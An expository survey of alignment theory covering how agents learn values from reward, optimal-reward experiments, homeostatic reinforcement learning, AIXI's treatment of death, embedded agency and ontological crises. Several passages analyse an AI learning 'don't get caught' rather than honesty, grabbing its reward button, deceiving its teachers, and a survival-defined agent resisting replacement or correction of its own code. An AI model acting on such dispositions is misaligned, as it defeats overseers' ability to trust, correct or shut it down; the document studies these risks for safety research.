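An agent that never stops learning its values from reward will end up valuing whatever the reward function rewards, including what it rewards by mistake, while one that stops is left with the values it has at the time. Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) examines this choice. It describes the brain, and a future AI that works like it, as updating both its beliefs about the world and its desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The AI has to keep updating its beliefs to be useful, but its designers could slow or stop the updates to its desires.

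The simplest policy is to stop all the rewards after a set time, as happens to the social values in the experiment. Byrnes thinks this is too crude because it relies on the agent learning the intended lesson before the loopholes, and the order may be the reverse. In his example, an AI being taught not to mislead people finds that they get annoyed when they notice, so it will probably learn "don't get caught" first. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong lesson. Potapov and Rodionov's agent faced no such ambiguity because the penalty followed the bad action every time.

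Byrnes suggests that human compassion depends on a more selective policy. In his simplified hypothesis, the brain learns what other people's feelings are like when they are physically present. When they are absent, it still applies what it has learned but stops updating it. Otherwise, people would gradually learn that cheating an absent friend has no unpleasant consequences. The agent with stored values also keeps what it learned after the source of that learning is gone. But its copy of its old values never changes, whereas a person starts learning again when the friend comes back.

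A commenter on the post doubted that innate social instincts account for so much of morality. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering every day without objecting to slavery. The commenter thinks much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, which people absorb until they feel it. This resembles the suggestion by Potapov and colleagues that society accumulates objectives and passes them on. If the commenter is right, some of the most important changes in a person's values happen long after childhood, and a system that fixed its values at the end of childhood would miss them.

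The agent may also decide for itself whether its desires keep changing. Byrnes says that he has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. An AI that understood its own learning could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Whether this is good depends on what it wants at that point, which depends on the order in which it happened to learn things. Byrnes offers no solution, and he does not think there is a safe middle position. An agent whose desires keep changing will exploit its reward, and one whose desires are fixed may apply them badly when its concepts change.

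### Correcting a value that the agent has learned wrongly

Suppose a robot's teachers scold it whenever it goes near the stairs, and it stores a strong dislike of the stairs. Later they install a ramp, and the workshop that repairs its limbs moves to the floor above. The stairs are now harmless and the robot would last longer if it went up, but the stored penalty outweighs any ordinary reward it could find there. The published experiment could not reveal this kind of error because the bad action stayed bad. The agent in that experiment also carried some out-of-date preferences about ordinary rewards into the second stage, because its values in the first stage came from the penalty and the ordinary rewards together.

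A more serious error can occur if the robot gets hold of the reward button while its values are still forming. Holding the button brings more reward than anything else, so the robot stores a high value for doing so and will go on wanting to do it after the rewards have stopped. The method protects the agent from reward tampering only if its teachers prevent tampering throughout the first stage.

Potapov and Rodionov rely on teachers to correct such errors by steering the agent into states it already dislikes. This works as long as most of the lower values are sound and the agent is weak enough to steer. If a lower value is wrong, teachers who appeal to it will pass the error up to the next level.

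*Beyond Rewards and Values*, a post about a universal agent without rewards, proposes repeated corrections. The agent learns from recorded examples of good behaviour, giving more weight to simpler policies that would have produced the same actions. It then acts on its own for a while, and people judge what it did and add only the good actions to its examples. The post's example is an agent that has learned to avoid punishment when its teachers wanted it to obey the law. The two policies lead to the same behaviour until the agent becomes able to cheat the police, and a new round of teaching is then supposed to distinguish them. But people can reject only the bad actions they discover, and an agent that can deceive the police can probably deceive its teachers. The post therefore recommends short intervals between rounds, so that people can still switch the agent off.

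Another possibility is to skip the rewards and attach value directly to a concept that the agent has already learned. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes described how this might be done with the concept of "human flourishing". He argued that the AI would not trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values, which are about people and not about its own beliefs. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not let a villain destroy it and then pretend that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon. But Byrnes also asked how anyone could tell that they had found the concept of human flourishing and not, for example, the concept of a person saying those words. He has since become more pessimistic about the plan.

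Even values that an agent has learned correctly may not last. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses three ways an AI with human-like social instincts could go wrong. It might care about the wrong set of beings. Its honesty and helpfulness might depend, as they may in people, on living among others of roughly equal power. And its desires about how the world should turn out might gradually crowd out its desires to behave well. Potapov and Rodionov's comparison with raising children is weakest on the second problem, because a child grows up to be about as powerful as its parents, while a universal agent might become far more powerful than its teachers.

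## The view that selection over many agents should set the reward

Natural selection, rather than a designer, set the rewards that start a child's learning, such as relief from hunger or a parent's approval. People inherited them from ancestors who left more descendants because of what they found rewarding. The fifth view takes this as a model for artificial agents. The designer selects among many agents by survival, or by whatever else matters in the end, but no agent has to pursue that standard itself. Each agent spends its life maximising a reward, and the designer keeps the rewards under which agents do best by the standard.

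The idea builds on the remark by Potapov and colleagues that only evolution could optimise a bare objective of staying alive. It also makes the designer's task easier in one respect, because the designer need not know beforehand which drives lead to success, as long as they can tell a successful life from a failure once it is over.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated this idea as a precise problem. They start with a learning agent *A*, a set of candidate rewards, and a range of environments in which the agent might find itself. A fitness function *F* then gives a score to the agent's whole history. Written out in full, the optimal reward is

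$$r^*:=\arg\max_{r}\;\sum_{E}P(E)\sum_{h}P(h\mid A,r,E)\,F(h)$$

Here *P*(*E*) is the probability of environment *E*, and *P*(*h* | *A*, *r*, *E*) is the probability that the agent lives through history *h* if it learns in *E* with reward *r*. The agent maximises *r* and needs no access to *F*. *r* and *F* can look completely different, since a reward is judged only by how well agents with that reward score on *F*. The simplest way to solve the problem is to simulate many lives with each candidate reward and keep the reward with the highest average fitness.

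### The hungry-thirsty experiment

Singh and colleagues tried this in a world of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. In each life, food was in one randomly chosen corner and water was in another. Eating ended the agent's hunger for one step. After the agent drank, its thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent could not eat. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, so drinking raised fitness only by allowing the agent to eat.

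The agent lived for 75,000 steps and learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action in each state. Its reward could depend only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers between −1 and 1 defined it completely. Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 such rewards. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
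| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. That row contains a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward that did better than the best hunger-only reward had a penalty of this kind.

In principle, the agent could have learned to drink without the penalty, because it had to drink in order to eat and would eventually have learned this through Q-learning with a reward for eating. But the connection is hard to learn. Even if the food is only five moves from the water and every move succeeds, thirst will return before the agent arrives on 41% of trips. An agent that does not yet know the way will usually be thirsty again long before it finds the food. With a thirst penalty, drinking raises its reward immediately.

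Fitness also depended on the size of the penalty for thirst, peaking at 0.04 per step and falling quickly on either side. At that penalty, a drink is worth about 0.4, because it prevents thirst for ten steps on average, while a meal raises the reward by about 0.5. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too little.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The food was in closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent so rewarded learned to open empty boxes in the first half of its life and could eat as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward based on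 fitness alone had to start learning when the food appeared.

This supports the suggestion by Potapov and colleagues that curiosity can serve survival. But the experimenters had decided that rewards could depend on thirst and on the state of the boxes. The search found useful weights for these features, but it could not have found a thirst penalty if they had left thirst out.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

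The optimal reward is defined for a particular agent, so it may depend on how well that agent learns and plans. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a separate reward helps because of limits in how well agents learn and plan. They simulated a bird that hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible, and whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared in another corridor.

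In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst starting position, it had to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that ended with eating the worm. With a shorter horizon, it saw no difference between its plans and moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place, and searched for the best mixture of this reward and the reward for eating worms. The mixture made the bird explore more systematically, and at some planning depths it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, no mixture did better than the reward for worms alone.

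In another version, the bird could plan without limit but could not see a worm until it reached one, and did not remember which corridors it had checked. With a reward for worms alone, it caught fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random caught about 600. With the best mixture of rewards, which gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as worms, it caught about 7,450. A bird that tracked the worm's possible locations caught about 11,530.

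Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. If so, AIXI would not need a thirst penalty to help it plan, because it considers every plan to the end of its life. It could do worse with a reward that suits a weaker agent. For example, a bird that could see the worm and plan without limit would have little reason to go straight to it if its reward were still the mixture that favours novelty.

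However, an agent with unlimited planning can still lack information about its environment. The unlimited agent in their conjecture is the best possible agent for its environment, whereas AIXI starts out ignorant of its own. If AIXI were rewarded only for being alive, it would still need some sign of whether its prospects were getting better or worse. A selected reward can provide one, because it reflects what helped or harmed earlier agents. But the designer of a universal agent could also build this information into its initial beliefs, for example by giving more weight to programs in which falls are fatal. Selection would then shape what the agent expects, and the reward could still be only for being alive.

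### Agents that inherit their standards

Singh and colleagues searched a list of rewards they had drawn up themselves. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had earlier asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each of their agents had two small neural networks. One chose the agent's actions and changed as the agent learned. The other rated the agent's situation, using inherited settings that stayed fixed for life. The agent became more likely to repeat an action if the rating rose afterward, and less likely if it fell.

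Ackley and Littman's agents lived among plants, trees and carnivores, and died when they ran out of energy or health. Nobody told them that carnivores were bad, but an agent whose inherited network rated being near carnivores highly would learn to approach them, and was then less likely to leave offspring. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more successful than populations with only one of them. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that a system of motivation like this inherited network has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

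Their paper reported few of the settings and no statistical tests. For *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) therefore rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

| Kind of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
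| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination again did best, but evolution added only about 60 steps to what learning alone achieved, and evolution without learning did worse than random movement. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules added about 200 steps. In these trials, the learner's design therefore mattered more than whether it inherited its standards. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo set a limit of 2,000 steps because of their hardware, and this may have left selection too little time to have much effect.

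These figures also measure the survival of a population, which can last a long time even if its members die young. A designer who wants one particular robot to last would have to select for long individual lives.

### Reward as a return to balance

Animals have to keep their temperature, blood sugar and other bodily variables within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that reward measures progress towards an ideal value, or set point, for each variable. They call the distance from the set points the drive:

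$$D(H_t)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i}\left|h_i^*-h_{i,t}\right|^{n}}\qquad\qquad r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

Here *H*ₜ is the state of the body at time *t*, *h*ᵢ,ₜ is the value of variable *i* at that time, and *h*ᵢ* is its set point. The numbers *m* and *n* determine how quickly the drive grows as the body moves away from balance.

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal whose blood sugar is three units too low, with everything else at its set point, has a drive of √81 = 9. A snack that raises blood sugar by one unit reduces the drive to √16 = 4, so its reward is 5. A second snack has a reward of 3 and a third has a reward of 1. A fourth would overshoot the set point, so its reward would be −1. If the animal's temperature is also three units from its set point, the first snack's reward is only about 2.9, which fits the finding that one urgent need weakens the appeal of things that satisfy another.

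Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to balance as possible, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. If time passes in steps and *γ* is the discount, the total reward can be rearranged as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t=D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

The animal cannot change its starting drive *D*(*H*₀), so it can increase the total only by reducing its later drives. Without discounting, the intermediate gains and losses would cancel, so starving for a week and then recovering would count the same as eating regularly, even though the animal might die before recovering.

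The theory offers a partial answer to the problem of learning about death without dying. In one simulation, agents started 30 units from a single set point and moved one unit at a time, at first without any preference. Each step away from the set point brought a small punishment, so they turned back long before reaching the extremes. None of 100,000 agents went more than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 steps. But no state in this simulation was fatal. If death had come at 35 units, some agents would probably have died before learning to turn back. The method also needs danger to increase gradually, as when a robot's temperature rises towards a dangerous level. It would not help a robot learn to avoid a cliff, because the robot's body is undamaged until it falls.

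*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) later used the theory to explain how dopamine responses to salt depend on the need for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) extended it to long-term feeding. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets *m*, *n* and the set points, but they did not simulate this part of the account.

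### The cost of selection

Selection removes a dangerous drive only after some of the agents that have it have failed. In the hungry-thirsty experiment, each reward consisted of only four numbers, yet running just one lifetime per reward takes 243 million steps. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out that such an exhaustive search does not scale. Failures in simulation do little harm, but a reward that suits a simulation may not suit the world outside it, and few people would accept breaking thousands of robots to get a better one.

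Learning can make selection more efficient. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Hinton and Nowlan consider a neural network with 20 possible connections, which works only if every connection is set correctly. There are about a million combinations, and almost-right networks do no better than other wrong ones, so without learning, selection cannot favour them. If an agent inherits ten correct settings and can change the other ten during its life, it has only 1,024 combinations to try and may find the right one. Agents that inherit more correct settings tend to find it sooner, so selection can favour them. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

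It may also be possible to improve a reward without replacing the agent. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts an agent's reward during its lifetime, using what happens to the agent as evidence. This could work well for a goal like catching worms, where the designer can see whether the catch is improving. It is less useful for bare survival, which gives the designer no ongoing measure of progress.

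### Drives that outlast their usefulness

Even a drive that selection has shaped well can stop promoting fitness when the environment changes. Keramati and Gutkin think animals use taste and smell to estimate how much food or drink will help them before their bodies have absorbed it. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water when it came by mouth, but not when it went straight to the stomach. Taste is a good guide where sweet things contain energy, but saccharin is attractive despite having no calories. When Keramati and Gutkin simulated very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward, their agent kept eating after it had reached its set point. Knowing that taste can mislead may not stop a person from wanting the food.

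The hungry-thirsty agent has a similar weakness. Its thirst penalty suits a world in which thirst returns at a certain rate. If thirst returned half as often, selection might well favour a different penalty, but an agent already alive would keep the old one.

A designer can guard against this by selecting rewards in many different environments. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the positions of food and water changed from life to life, so the reward could not depend on them and the agent had to learn them. Sorg and colleagues first placed a bird in a world with a dark room where it could not tell its position. With a reward for worms alone, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side. The best reward included a penalty for being in places that the bird's model predicted badly, so the bird went round the room. They then used this reward in a world where a fan blew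 the bird backwards. The bird got 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 under the best reward for that world and 0.034 under a reward for worms alone.

A general drive to avoid what one cannot predict may therefore remain useful after changes that would make a taste for sweetness harmful. Sorg and colleagues call this result small and preliminary, and the two worlds were very similar. Varying the environments prepares agents only for the kinds of change the designer thought to include.

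The remaining reply is that selection can continue, so that later agents have drives that suit the new conditions. This works for a population whose members are replaceable, but it does not help a single universal agent that is meant to last. That agent's reward stays the same however much it learns, and selection can correct the mistake only in its successors.

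## Can survival be defined precisely enough to maximise?

A designer can select agents for survival by observing from outside whether each one still works. An agent that is to maximise its own survival needs a definition it can apply from the inside. Potapov and colleagues doubted that anyone could give such a definition precisely in advance, and they also held that a lone agent cannot predict a death it has never experienced. Work on universal agents now contains several exact definitions, so we can check both claims.

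### Survival as unchanged code

Ring and Orseau define survival in terms of the agent's program. They extend their earlier thought experiment about the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In the extended version, the agent's program is a text inside the environment. The environment can read and overwrite this text, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever it contains. At each step, the survival agent sees its current code and gets a utility of 1 if the code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. It maximises the sum of these utilities over a fixed number of future steps.

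This is the two-valued objective that Potapov and colleagues criticised, with an exact test for "alive". It can be more informative than they suggested, because death can be temporary. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment in which action 1 is harmless and action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step before the environment restores it. The restored agent can find the gap in its history and learn from it.

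The same example shows why the survival agent stops exploring in some environments. Harmless actions already earn the maximum, so the agent has reason to try action 0 again only if it might learn something useful. Once it considers this environment probable enough, the possible benefit of learning no longer outweighs the expected harm, and it never takes action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or would show how to avoid some other danger, the agent will not find out.

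Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box comes to behave like the survival agent, but their argument covers a special case. The agent already knows its environment, and the box can change the reward it sees without hiding any other information. The only program that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The reward-seeker itself sets the box to show 1. It therefore receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, which makes its objective the same as the survival agent's. But if the replacement could be another clever program that also set the box to 1, the reward would continue after the original code had gone. The reward-seeker would then have no reason to resist being replaced, while the survival agent still would.

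A faster or more reliable version of the agent would be a replacement of this kind. The definition therefore implies that the survival agent cannot permanently improve its own code, though Ring and Orseau do not draw this conclusion. Suppose a robot will run for 100 more steps as it is, or for 1,000 if it corrects an error in its program. It scores 100 if it leaves the error alone and 0 if it corrects it, because the corrected robot counts as dead. It could accept a temporary change if it expected to get its old code back soon enough. It can still learn, because its history is separate from its code. But if the code were a neural network that learned by adjusting its own connections, the robot would count as dead the first time it learned something.

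The definition also ignores the body. A robot that has lost its limbs counts as alive as long as its program is intact. A designer could relax the test to accept any code close enough to the original, but would then have to decide which changes an agent survives. The exact test was a way to avoid that decision.

### Death as the end of perception

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more percepts and so takes no more actions. This definition does not refer to the agent's code or body.

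AIXI's mathematics already allows for this. Some of the programs it considers produce a few percepts and then nothing more, and AIXI cannot exclude them beforehand because no algorithm can identify all of them. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For a model *ν*, a history *h*, an action *a* and possible percepts *e*, it is

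$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)$$

Suppose a model gives a robot a 70% chance of seeing a clear path next, a 20% chance of seeing an obstacle, and no chance of seeing anything else. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the 10% loss as the robot's chance of death.

They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. The equivalent environment has an added death percept with a reward of 0, which is given the missing 10% of probability and repeats forever. Every policy keeps the same value, because a missing reward and a reward of zero both add nothing to the total. The agent can therefore take death into account without a concept of it. This weakens Potapov and colleagues' argument that a good objective can't be set until the agent has the right concepts.

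A designer who wanted survival itself to be the goal could give the agent a reward of 1 for every percept and discount later rewards. The agent would then maximise a discounted count of the steps it expects to live through. This utility function is continuous, so a best policy exists, and in this sense survival can be defined precisely enough to maximise. However, the definition does not quite match what the robot's builders want, because a robot at the bottom of a cliff would count as alive if its broken camera kept sending it black images.

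### Why the zero point matters

Adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change what a reward maximiser does, because it changes the value of every plan equally. If the model includes death, the agent receives the extra amount only for the steps it lives through, so a positive amount favours longer lives and a negative amount favours shorter ones.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove two results about an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and the agent has some option with a positive value, it will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available, because death is worth 0 and everything else is worth less. The first result covers only certain death, so it does not rule out risking death for a large enough reward.

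Wyeth and Hutter call the environment behind the example of light and heavy work "perilous". With rewards of 1 and 2, light work for ever was worth 1 and heavy work, with its even chance of death, only 2/3. Now subtract 3 from both rewards, which Wyeth and Hutter do not do. Light work brings −2 and heavy work −1, and their values become

$$-2\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right)=-2\qquad\qquad -1\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\dots\right)=-\tfrac13$$

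The robot now prefers heavy work because that will probably end the negative rewards early. The dangers are the same as before, and heavy work still earns a reward exactly 1 higher than light work.

The designer can prevent this reversal by giving death an explicit value. If death brings −3 in every later step, heavy work is worth −7/3 and the robot chooses light work again. But somebody has to decide how bad death is compared with a day's work, and the robot's caution depends on that decision.

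Martin, Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest that the reversal could make agents safer. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it was able to, which might happen before it became dangerous to people. Designers would not have to specify or detect a forbidden act. Martin et al. accept that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that a fairly safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

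### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop making predictions because it is a poor model, even if the agent is in no danger.

They therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent considers every way of distributing it among possible futures, and judges each plan by the distribution that is worst for it. The calculation uses the Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities do not add up to 1. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is one with no reward, so the agent behaves as if the missing probability were a chance of death.

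The two interpretations differ in the perilous environment, where the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The worst future is then a reward of 1 for ever, which is as good as light work. If *W* is the value of always choosing heavy work,

$$W=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12 W\right)+\tfrac12\cdot 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\tfrac43$$

The first term covers the case where the reward of 2 arrives and the robot faces the same choice again. The second covers the case where the model makes no further predictions. Heavy work is now worth more than light work. Another option, normalisation, ignores the loss by scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter point out that heavy work is worth more under the ignorance interpretation than under the death interpretation. The other figures follow from the definitions.

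| Treatment of the missing probability | Light work, reward 1 | Heavy work, reward 2 | Light work, reward −2 | Heavy work, reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Under the ignorance interpretation, subtracting 3 no longer changes the robot's choice. But the robot chooses the risky heavy work both times, because the set of possible rewards contains nothing lower than the reward for light work. If the original set had also included 0, heavy work would have been worth 2/3 before the subtraction and −7/3 after it, and the robot would have chosen light work both times. Its caution therefore depends on the lowest reward the designer included, even if the robot never receives it.

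Wyeth and Hutter's interpretation has a mathematical advantage. Under suitable conditions, a program can compute rising estimates that approach a policy's value, which is not generally possible under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance alone justifies expecting the worst.

### Why a surviving agent underestimates its risk

If semimeasure loss does mean death, AIXI assigns death some probability from the start, but lowers that estimate as it survives. Suppose a robot begins with two equally probable models of a cliff path, identical except that each trip carries a 10% risk of death in one and no risk in the other. Each trip the robot survives multiplies the odds on the dangerous model by 0.9. After 50 trips, that model has a probability of about 0.5%. The robot's estimate of the risk of the next trip has fallen from 5% to 0.05%,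 although the actual risk is still 10% if the dangerous model is correct.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove a general version of this result. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its immediate risk of death almost certainly approaches zero over an unlimited life, whatever the true risk. AIXI's reasoning is reasonable, because surviving a trip is evidence that the path is safe. If the risk is 10%, only about one robot in 200 survives 50 trips. But only the robot's death would favour the dangerous model over its safe counterpart, and the robot cannot learn from its own death.

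The estimate falls only for actions the agent takes. A robot that has never jumped off the cliff has no evidence to distinguish a model in which the jump is fatal from one in which it is harmless. It can go on treating the jump as dangerous even after becoming confident that it will live for ever if it stays away from the edge.

Potapov and colleagues were therefore wrong to suppose that a lone agent without specific prior knowledge can give no probability to a death it has never experienced, because a broad enough set of models includes death from the beginning. They were closer to the truth about learning, since the agent's experience can never make a model with a fatal risk more probable relative to an otherwise identical model without it. The probability of death that the robot assigns to an untried jump therefore depends largely on the weights it initially gave its models.

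### Whether AIXI could foresee the destruction of its body

AIXI models death as the end of its stream of percepts. Builders who want a robot to survive are worried about damage to the machine, and AIXI may not connect that damage with the end of its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI can adapt its actions to what it sees, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its rule for choosing them.

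Bensinger (2014) explores the consequences in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Rob's main example is an agent that drops an anvil on its own head. AIXI cannot consider that its decisions might depend on the hardware the anvil would smash. If it had learned about its camera, it might even expect to see better if the lens were removed.

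Xia first suggests training AIXI to avoid danger by lowering its reward as it approaches a cliff, or by tampering harmlessly with its hardware so that it learns how its body works. Rob replies that some dangers give no warning, and that an agent meant to rescue mountaineers cannot just avoid cliffs. The programmers can punish only what they recognise as dangerous. AIXI may also notice that punishments come only when somebody is near the button, and try the cliff when nobody is there. These are good objections to relying on training alone, though they also apply to other reward-trained agents.

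Xia then proposes adding programs that halt to the models AIXI considers. Rob answers that a program that reproduces all past percepts and then stops when the anvil falls will always be more complex than some program that reproduces them and carries on. He also says that AIXI is bound to rule out death, which is too strong if semimeasure loss counts as death, since AIXI's models already include some that stop. But his point about complexity could still matter a great deal. If the rule for stopping takes 20 extra bits, the fatal model gets about a millionth of the weight of the model that carries on. A robot that expects to collect one pebble a day for 5,000 days would then expect to lose only 0.005 pebbles by jumping off a cliff, and would jump for a single pebble.

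A defender of AIXI can question whether death needs an extra rule. The shortest program that predicts the robot's percepts might simulate the physical world and output what the camera sends. Once the anvil has destroyed the camera, this program would need an extra rule to keep producing percepts. Bensinger holds that simpler programs could match such a model's past predictions and then continue differently, but he does not prove it. The dispute depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written. Bensinger concedes that a series like 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 would lead AIXI to expect 2 and then endless zeros. AIXI might therefore foresee a slow decline, such as a battery running down, more easily than a fall.

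Xia also asks why AIXI could not learn about death from others. People see others die and conclude that they are mortal too, because they think of themselves as the same kind of thing. AIXI can accurately predict that a crushed robot will stop moving, but it does not occur in any of its own models, so it cannot infer its own fate from that of a similar agent.

### Agents that belong to the world they model

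An agent that is physically part of its environment has the opposite problem to AIXI's. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such an agent, called Emmy. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Bayesian reasoning like AIXI's needs hypotheses that each describe a complete world, but Emmy may be unable to store even one correct hypothesis.

An agent may need only a rough model of itself to survive. Emmy does not need to simulate her own brain to predict that she will do nothing after an anvil has crushed it. Predicting what she would do with a better brain would be harder, because she would need to anticipate decisions she cannot yet work out. An agent might therefore learn to avoid damage well before it could judge whether an upgrade was worth having.

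The most direct way to put AIXI inside its own models is to have it predict its actions and percepts together, as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter find that this can fail even in an environment where each percept just repeats the action before it. Some specially chosen sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever predicting the percepts reliably, though Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one itself. With normalised probabilities, the agent does learn any deterministic environment in its class. But normalisation removes the missing probability that Martin, Everitt and Hutter read as death, so the agent would need an explicit death state to allow for its own death.

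A more developed approach gives the agent's models access to a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that lets the models include other agents of the same kind as the agent. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a related theory, in which agents weigh possible universes that each describe the agent's own behaviour along with everything around it. The paper proves that there is a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. What an agent learns about itself is then evidence about similar agents, and vice versa. The paper uses this mainly to explain cooperation. For example, an agent playing against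 an exact copy of itself can expect that if it cooperates, the copy will too.

The same kind of inference might answer Bensinger's objection about learning from others. A robot that had seen similar robots stop acting after a fall could treat this as evidence about its own future. That would be an advance on AIXI, but predicting its own choices is not the same as knowing how its hardware can fail. The robot would still learn only from histories in which it had survived, so a run of lucky escapes could mislead it as it misleads AIXI.

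### Keeping options open

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that universal agents naturally try to keep their options open. If so, a designer might not need to define survival, since a destroyed agent has no options. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. A robot that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of empowerment, while one stuck in a ditch has none. Earlier accounts explained power-seeking as a means of getting more reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that it also follows from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep many actions available.

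They start from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions, and add a penalty for the difference between its predicted policy and the best one. In a formula for estimating empowerment, the same difference is the amount by which the estimate falls short. The difference shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that the agent has then maximised empowerment.

This conclusion does not seem to follow. When the shortfall disappears, the estimate of empowerment is accurate, but empowerment may still be low. The robot in the ditch could accurately estimate its empowerment as zero. And if all its rewards were negative, its best policy might be to destroy itself, so moving closer to that policy would not preserve its options. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual and report no experiments.

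A designer could still add empowerment to the objective deliberately. Empowerment would fall when a robot lost a limb, giving a warning that a count of steps survived does not. But it would be another proxy for survival. It could reward a robot for standing at the edge of a cliff, where the robot can do everything it could do a few steps back and can also jump off.

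## What happens to a goal when the agent's concepts change?

An agent can use a definition of survival only while its world model contains the things the definition mentions, and learning can remove them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and things that a world model uses to describe the world. If a designer states a goal in one ontology and the agent then adopts a better ontology, the agent may no longer be able to tell which states are good.

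His example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal does too. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and need not appear at all. It now predicts the world better, but its goal refers to things that are missing from its model.

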